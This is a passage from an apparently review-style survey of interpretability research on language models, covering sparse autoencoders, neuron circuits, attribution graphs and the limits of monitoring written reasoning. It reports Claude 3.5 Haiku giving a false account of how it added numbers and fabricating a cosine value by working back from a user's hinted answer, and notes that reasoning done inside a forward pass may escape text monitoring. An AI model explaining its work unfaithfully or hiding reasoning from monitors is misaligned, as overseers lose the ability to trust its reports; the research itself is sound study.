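Some faults of SAEs follow from their training objective. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, and no size is obviously right. Absorption is a worse problem. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "the word short" as separate directions. An accurate dictionary would use both features for the token "short". But the SAE can reconstruct the token just as well, with a lower sparsity penalty, by learning a single feature that combines the two and leaving "starts with S" off for this word. Someone who looks up the "starts with S" feature will see that it fires on words that begin with S, but will not see the exceptions. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical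 framework for such mismatches. It treats a concept as a set of data points, so the question becomes how well the sets a human would draw match the sets the SAE has learned.

SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of the activation. The usual measures made this look minor until Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, expressed it in terms of compute. Replacing a model's activations at a single layer with the output of one of the best SAEs of the time usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The problem is worse for a circuit, which needs SAEs at several layers. Bushnaq pointed out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, which a linear scale hides. Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that the conversion into compute is hard to do well. Another problem is that SAEs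 trained on networks with random weights can produce features that look meaningful.

The benchmark SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) scores sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on eight measures, including practical tasks such as removing knowledge from a model. Across more than 200 SAEs, a better balance of reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on the practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly worse on these traditional measures but were clearly better at separating concepts.

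In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether SAE features help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit that data well but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. As a result, the team made SAE research a lower priority. SAEs also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models and detecting concepts. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University recalls the AxBench result and the complaint that training SAEs is more art than science.

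These are fair tests of whether SAEs are the best tool for finding something already known. But probes need labelled examples, and SAEs were originally attractive because they might find things nobody had thought to label. The negative results are less relevant to that use.

SAE features capture something about how a model uses its activations that arbitrary directions do not. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of features add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, ran the model with 384 random subsets of them removed, and fitted a formula that gives each feature one fixed effect. On held-out subsets for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the formula left about 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with about 12% when they described the same part of the activation using randomly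 rotated directions. The SAE directions did better in all 18 combinations of model and task.

Even so, the effects of features are not fully additive. When Ma and colleagues combined several features to steer a model on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the additive formula ranked the combinations only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59 between predicted and actual order. A formula that included interactions between pairs of features reached 0.78. The study also compared SAE features with random rotations, not with neurons, and left in place whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

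### Circuits made of neurons

Most earlier studies of SAE circuits compared them with the entries of the MLP layer's output, which they mistakenly called neurons. Each entry is a mixture of neurons, because the output matrix W_out has already combined their activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the neurons' activations before W_out is applied.

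Individual neurons are special in a way that individual entries of the residual stream are not. If we rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, the model behaves identically (normalisation aside), so no particular entry is special. This doesn't work inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A neuron is therefore a good place to represent something that is useful to keep separate from everything else.

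Arora and colleagues, mostly at the research lab Transluce, tested Llama-3.1-8B on sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which it should prefer "have" to "has". Circuits found by measuring neurons were about 100 times smaller than those found by measuring the MLP's output, though SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller. The researchers closed this gap with a better way of estimating each neuron's effect. It freezes the nonlinear steps at the values they take on the given input and needs one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. With this method, keeping only about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them destroyed it.

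They also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that match the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's answer in the way its label suggested, except for the "state" group, which had no effect on the top answer. For most of 50 such questions, altering a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

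This is strong evidence that neurons are a fair starting point for tracing circuits. Arora and colleagues ask anyone proposing a new kind of learned feature to compare it with neurons, which seems reasonable given the earlier comparisons. But the 23 neurons were chosen by hand because they made sense, and the other 234 also met the threshold for influence.

### Are neurons "already clean"?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the much bolder argument that the field had misread its founding examples. Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, had helped produce those examples when he co-wrote *Zoom In*. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. Its evidence comes from image models and language models, and the two sets differ a good deal in strength.

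The evidence from image models comes mostly from InceptionV1, the network that Olah's group had studied. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer then made sense. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated things together.

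Cammarata also went back to the original examples. *Zoom In* described a car feature that appeared to spread over a set of dog neurons, and interpreted this as storage for later layers to read back. Cammarata now finds that nothing reads that combination. He attributes the cat-and-car neuron to a V shape shared by cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on an interview in MIT Technology Review. Retraining a network with one thing changed is a proper experiment, and it is persuasive evidence that InceptionV1 did not need superposition to look messy. The result may not extend to language models, which have to deal with far more concepts than an image classifier with a fixed list of categories.

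For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. These need a little explanation, because neurons in current models differ from those in the original transformer. Most now compute

activation = SiLU(g · x′) × (u · x′)

where g and u are two rows of input weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate. The second can have either sign, so a neuron can either add its output vector to the stream or subtract it. Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

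The two figures are hard to compare because the models, tools and criteria all changed between them. A neuron with a different role at each pole, for example, would count as two successes in the new audit but as polysemantic in the old one. Cammarata says the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. One neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to voyages in general and to steam engines. He thinks such neurons start with one meaning and extend to related ones. His clearest example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its history explains a link that would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron. But a plausible story can link almost any two things, so this explanation needs evidence from training.

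### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper in November, reported more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that, like Solar Open 2, uses only a few of its MLP blocks for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks on every forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

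Tigges and colleagues then classified what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had either one function or one that greatly outweighed the others. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado that occasionally works as a neuron for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

To test whether a short description captures a neuron, the researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This was the easiest test, because random text is rarely about the neuron's subject, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the model had to predict the neuron's value at each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, substituted the predicted values, and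 measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, the repair was 73% of the maximum possible with such a substitution. They also used the descriptions to write new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only loosely summarized past examples would probably not have produced such texts.

The weak activations are a harder problem. Bushnaq's warning about SAEs, that a small rise in loss near the bottom of the curve can represent a lot of lost ability, applies equally to the 2.9% rise here. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) accepted the 2.9% budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5%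 in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number grew in all four families of dense models (those that aren't mixture-of-experts), though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them.

The same study found that Tigges and colleagues had left out a block that every token passes through. With that block included, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router, which assigns tokens to blocks, had already grouped similar tokens. That may not be true of the Qwen model, where the choice of block depends much less on which token it is.

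### What a neuron writes

Most of this work judges a neuron by what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what each neuron contributes, by reading its output weights with the Jacobian lens, a linear map that shows which words an internal state makes the model more likely to output.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the prompts would see two unrelated topics, and the automated description of the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's effect on the output is simpler to describe, because it is the same in both cases. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

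This finding is narrower than it may sound, because a neuron would still pass the test if it contributed one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another. The "John" neuron also has a single function only if adding a word counts as a function, since the two Johns share only their name. Still, the result weakens the case that reading neurons is hopeless, because the damaging kind of superposition mixes unrelated meanings at the same moment.

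Shone and Dunlap address two further objections to reading a model neuron by neuron: that representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to relate, and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented things related to the fact.

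The second part of the study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons on practical tasks like those SAEs had failed at. Neurons chosen from their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons therefore have the same weakness as SAEs in detection, but using them requires no training.

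### From readable parts to an explanation

Critics of the October essay doubted that reading individual neurons gets anyone much closer to understanding a large model, though they mostly did not dispute its claims about particular neurons. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, cited in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay misleading about the state of the field. Potts called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not significantly change his views. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

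The number of neurons involved supports the critics. Arora and colleagues, who favor neurons, say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to group them and better automatic descriptions. Their 200 neurons account for one contrast, between a singular and a plural verb. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 to predict an ordinary token almost as well as usual, and labeling each one would not show how they combine.

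testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different worry. Elhage and colleagues had wanted to reverse engineer models partly in order to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. How far readable neurons help with this depends on which prompts researchers test. A neuron that is tidy on ordinary text may do something else on the rare prompt that matters, and a rise in average loss would hardly register it. (Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile turned away from decomposing whole models and towards present safety problems, as Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).)

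Neurons and learned features may suit different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression far more, because every layer has to pass its results through it. If both were compressed, the interference would probably be too great for the model to work. This would explain why neurons do so well in MLP circuits, and why SAE directions beat random ones in the residual stream, which has no neurons to use instead. The argument so far rests on plausibility and small models. On present evidence, though, it seems sensible to use neurons first for anything an MLP layer computes, and to keep learned features for the stream.

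### Decomposing the weights, or training them to be sparse

Neurons and SAE features both describe activations, while a third approach decomposes the weights. It trains many simple pieces to add up to each weight matrix, with only a few of them mattering for any given input. Each piece is part of the model itself, so researchers can test what it does by removing it. Linsefors cites VPD, a method of this kind from Goodfire, which found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If each neuron did several unrelated jobs, one would expect more pieces than neurons. This argument holds only if VPD found all the pieces, which is hard to check when nobody knows the model's true structure.

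Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read in the first place. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models down to the parts needed for a simple task, such as closing a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss. They were often small enough for a person to trace every connection, which is rarely possible in ordinary models. But for a given size, sparser weights make a model less capable. The researchers also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a leading model has thousands of times as many.

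Commercial models may be moving somewhat in this direction for other reasons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons let a layer hold more features without more of them being active at once, and mixture-of-experts designs force each token to use only a small part of the network. Developers adopted both to get better performance for their compute. If this is right, some of the improvement since 2023 comes from the models themselves, and a future architecture could undo it.

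## How is the reasoning behind a single answer traced?

The circuits in the previous sections explain how a model does a task, such as picking the indirect object, across many prompts. An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Its nodes are mostly the features active on that prompt, and its edges estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the activation of others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024.

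### Building the graph

The method first replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

f(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) f(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the stream at the input to layer ℓ, f(ℓ) holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the estimate of the layer's MLP output. Training jointly reduces the error of these estimates across all layers, with a penalty for using many features. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 22%.

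Ordinary transcoders, which write to a single layer, often produce long chains in which near-identical features activate one another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one chain consisted of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer version.

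The transcoder is too inaccurate to replace the MLPs on its own, because its errors build up from layer to layer. In an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same after this replacement on only half of a set of moderately hard prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate local model for each prompt. They copy the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original run and hold them fixed. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's estimate differs from the true MLP output. These steps guarantee that the local model gives exactly the original output, so the match doesn't show that the two models work the same way inside.

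With attention and normalisation frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum of the contributions from every direct route from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold is applied. Suppose three sources have activations 2, 1 and 4, and weights 0.6, 0.9 and −0.2. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives edges of 1.2, 0.9 and −0.8, which sum to an input of 1.3.

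Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers ignore the signs of the edges, rescale those entering each node so that they sum to one, and put the results in a matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The entry of B that links a node to the output measures the node's influence. Removing the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of the original number and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, and the researchers group by hand those that play the same role on this prompt. For an acronym that includes the word "Digital", for example, they grouped three features that respond to the word in different contexts, because only its first letter mattered.

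The finished graph describes the substitute model, so it provides only hypotheses about the real one. To test them, the researchers set a group of features in the real model to a negative multiple of its usual value and measure the effect on other groups and on the answer. They label and group the features before running the test. The test is still somewhat lenient, because they usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, and because the procedure guarantees that some effects on other features will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

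### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could be working out the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, made up of direct edges from Dallas to Austin.

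When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is the most convincing of the tests, because a model that relied only on the shortcut would still have answered "Austin". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but they had to inject the new features more strongly.

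### Choosing the rhyme first

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the language model Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model, which produces one token at a time, wrote the line without planning ahead and selected a rhyme only at the end.

Instead, the graph led back to the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" were active there, and they activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also affected words in the middle of the line by promoting features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

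The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also injected features for "green", taken from another poem, but this changed the ending only at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. After a first line about boxes of books, for example, the model wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green."

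These results are good evidence that the model can choose an ending early and build the line towards it. How often it does so is less clear, because the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two kinds of path at once. One kind estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other kind finds only the exact last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95.

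The feature for the pair works like an entry in an addition table, and there is a reason the model needs something like it. A feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

A feature that is on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" from the two numbers without an intermediate step.

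When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path collapsed and the rough path stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the numbers instead weakened the rough path and left the last-digit path unchanged. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although by the same logic the answer would have been 92.

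The addition-table feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to supply the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998.

### When the written working is different

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same rough and exact paths, with no sign of the carrying procedure. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in text but learns to add by a separate process.

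In their other, more worrying example, a problem required Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had got 4. Haiku cannot compute that cosine directly. According to the graph, it divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's working changed to reach the new one. On a problem Haiku could do, the square root of 0.64, the suggested answer did not affect the result.

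Lindsey and colleagues had a good idea beforehand of what they would find here. They also could not explain why the model used the user's answer at all, because the graph does not cover how the model came to attend to it.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those explanations cover only a small part of what the model did.

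The method's largest gap is in explaining attention. It copies the attention patterns from the original run, so a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph shows only that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting part, how the model found the earlier name, which older work on induction heads did explain. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active just after the "(B)" in the question, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are essentially useless.

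Error terms are another gap, because nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error term. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though an answer may depend on one feature switching another off, as happens when a model recognises a famous name. Features are also often narrower than the concept a researcher is looking for. For example, Haiku completed twelve different prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

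The transcoder may also compute the right output in a different way from the model. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread demonstrates this with transcoders for a tiny network that computes absolute values. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model with a known circuit, the cross-layer transcoder turned a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps, and that the usual sparsity penalty encouraged this. If the same happens in Haiku, the graphs probably understate how many steps the model takes. That would not cast doubt on the Texas step, which the transcoder found despite the bias, but it would make the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin less certain.

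Ameisen and colleagues compared predicted and actual effects more systematically for the 18-layer model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first. One layer after a change, the local model and the real one moved in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but discrepancies grew quickly over later layers.

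### How stable are the graphs?

The details of a graph would mean little if they changed greatly between similar prompts or between training runs of the dictionary. The evidence on prompts is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features that seemed to be shared between languages. Twenty were active for all three prompts, but only ten survived pruning in all three graphs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which traces the features behind a concept instead of an output token, reports a stable core across prompts. For a single prompt, it found that graphs for neighbouring layers overlapped by about 90% from the early intermediate layers onwards.

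An attribution graph predicts how an intervention will change the features that were active beforehand, on the assumption that the same features stay active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this assumption on TopK sparse autoencoders, which keep only the k features with the highest scores. Suppose k is 2 and the scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature then falls from 3 to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.9, while the graph predicts only that the second will fall by 0.2.

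In five public pairs of autoencoders for small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer between 74% and 89% of the time. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total change on average. Li's correction adds the predicted change to every score and then picks the top k again. On the main pair, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

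However, the correction made predictions about the model's behaviour worse. When Li wrote the predicted features back into the model and measured its preference for the right verb form, the corrected graph's predictions were off by 0.285 logits on average, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph. A prediction of no change would have been off by 0.237. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the autoencoder's description of the model, and less from the model itself.

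Li also compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. When features from one were rewritten as combinations of features from the other, they could reproduce 85% of a graph. This fell to 47% when the combinations could use only the second autoencoder's own active features. Most of the drop came from features just below the cutoff for being active.

Li used models with 70 and 160 million parameters and did not test cross-layer transcoders. An autoencoder without a fixed number of active features had much smaller errors, 0.075 before the correction and 0.022 after. Anthropic's transcoders use thresholds at which a feature jumps from zero, so they could have the same problem, but someone would need to measure it. Until then, it seems wise not to conclude much from whether a weak feature appears in a graph, and to rerun the model when the effect of an intervention matters.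 Rerunning was also faster than using the corrected graph for the numbers of interventions Li timed on a graphics processor.

### Labelling graphs automatically

An experienced researcher needs one to two hours to understand a graph, which rules out studying thousands of them by hand. Several teams have tried using language models to group and label the features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) grouped features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

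Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, worked with graphs made of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, they computed which words of the prompt drive it and which possible next tokens it raises or lowers. They clustered neurons that were similar in both respects and had a language model describe each cluster. They scored each description by how well a second model could use it to predict what drives the cluster and how the cluster affects the output. On the groups that people had made for the Dallas question, the second model predicted what drives a group about as well from machine-written descriptions as from human ones (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). It predicted a group's effect on the output better from the machine-written ones (0.81 against 0.65).

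Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They gave GPT-5 mini a short description of each feature in a graph of Gemma-2-2B and asked it to sort the features into groups. To compare these groups with human ones, they used 15 graphs that people had already annotated. They gave a language model a group's description and ten features, only one of which belonged to the group. The model picked the right feature 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% of the time for machine-made groups of similar size. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found the intermediate state or country 97 times. The right answer became more likely when that group was strengthened and less likely when it was suppressed. Annotating a small graph cost about 5 cents, and a large one about 60.

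At that price, they could annotate graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia and have another model choose ten for people to read. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

On arithmetic, though, the automatic labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure. In both studies, groups score higher when their descriptions are clear and predictive, but a clear description can still miss the mechanism. People make this mistake too. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the feature for 6 + 9 was a feature for sums that end in 5. They corrected the error only because they could check every two-digit sum, and most subjects don't allow such a complete check.

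### Other models, and larger ones

Other groups soon rebuilt the method for open models. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, these groups reproduced many of the original findings. The method now takes modest computing power for small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features per layer, in 17 hours on eight H100 chips.

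The rhyme finding has been harder to reproduce in other models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They describe their study as the largest of its kind on open models. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the text leading up to it.

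The simplest test was "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably, and the two smallest always chose "a". Removing the "accountant" features made models that had succeeded do worse. Multiplying those features by five often made models that had failed choose correctly, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the smaller models have at least a rudimentary form of the mechanism.

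Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of a couplet's first line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words they wrote before the rhyme did not make it easier to reach. These models keep track of the rhyme sound and mostly find a fitting word at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise in this way. The difference between these models and Haiku may come from size, since planning increased with size within the Qwen family, but the models were also trained differently and the two studies used different transcoders.

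Models with more than 14 billion parameters are harder to trace because few public transcoders exist for them. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports circuits in models as large as Llama-70B, but its "cross-layer transcoder" reconstructs each layer's state instead of predicting what the MLP adds, so its graphs are not comparable with Anthropic's. Graphs made of neurons need no transcoder, and Arora and colleagues have repeated their analyses on Qwen3 32B.

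## What is known about reasoning that a model does not write down?

A model's written reasoning can leave out or misdescribe the computation behind its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition did. Researchers use the term "unverbalised reasoning" for computation that affects an answer but does not appear in the text.

A transformer can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing it down. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so if a problem has too many dependent steps, the model must write down intermediate results and read them back. This makes the written text useful for monitoring, especially on hard tasks. But leading models can already do arithmetic with two or three dependent steps in one forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces a token. Nanda expects larger models to do more reasoning within a forward pass, possibly including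 the most worrying steps, and doesn't think that monitoring the text will work forever. He makes this argument in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited.

The work under review, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), gives the most extensive evidence so far about these unwritten steps. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

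### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the model's last steps to an unfinished state. If h is the residual-stream vector at some position after layer ℓ, the readout is

logit lens = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The result is a ranking of the tokens that the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. This works reasonably well in late layers. Earlier layers may represent the same concept by a different direction, and the readout then makes little sense.

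The Jacobian lens (J-lens) corrects for this difference. If we change h slightly, the final-layer vectors change too, both at the same position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over about 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

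J-lens = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens again.

The averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from how the model uses a concept in one context. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 2 when the text is about to name an animal. In a question about legs, the same push raises "8" by 2 and "spider" by 0.5, and in a story about an attic, it raises "web" by 2 and "spider" by 0.5. Averaged over the three contexts, the increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.67 for both "8" and "web". Averaged over a thousand contexts, effects specific to one context shrink towards zero, and the disposition to say "spider" remains.

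Counting later positions also helps the J-lens. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up basketball at "Jordan", even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word there. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens in tests.

The tuned lens also fits a linear map for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final output. The map therefore learns whatever correlates with that layer's state, including results that later layers have yet to compute. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to produce the answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

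### The J-space and how to edit it

Every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector at each layer, which is its row of the matrix W_U J(ℓ). There are more tokens than dimensions, so weighted sums of these vectors can produce any activation in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the J-space to activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and these components account for at most about 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

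To test what a concept does, the researchers exchange it for another:

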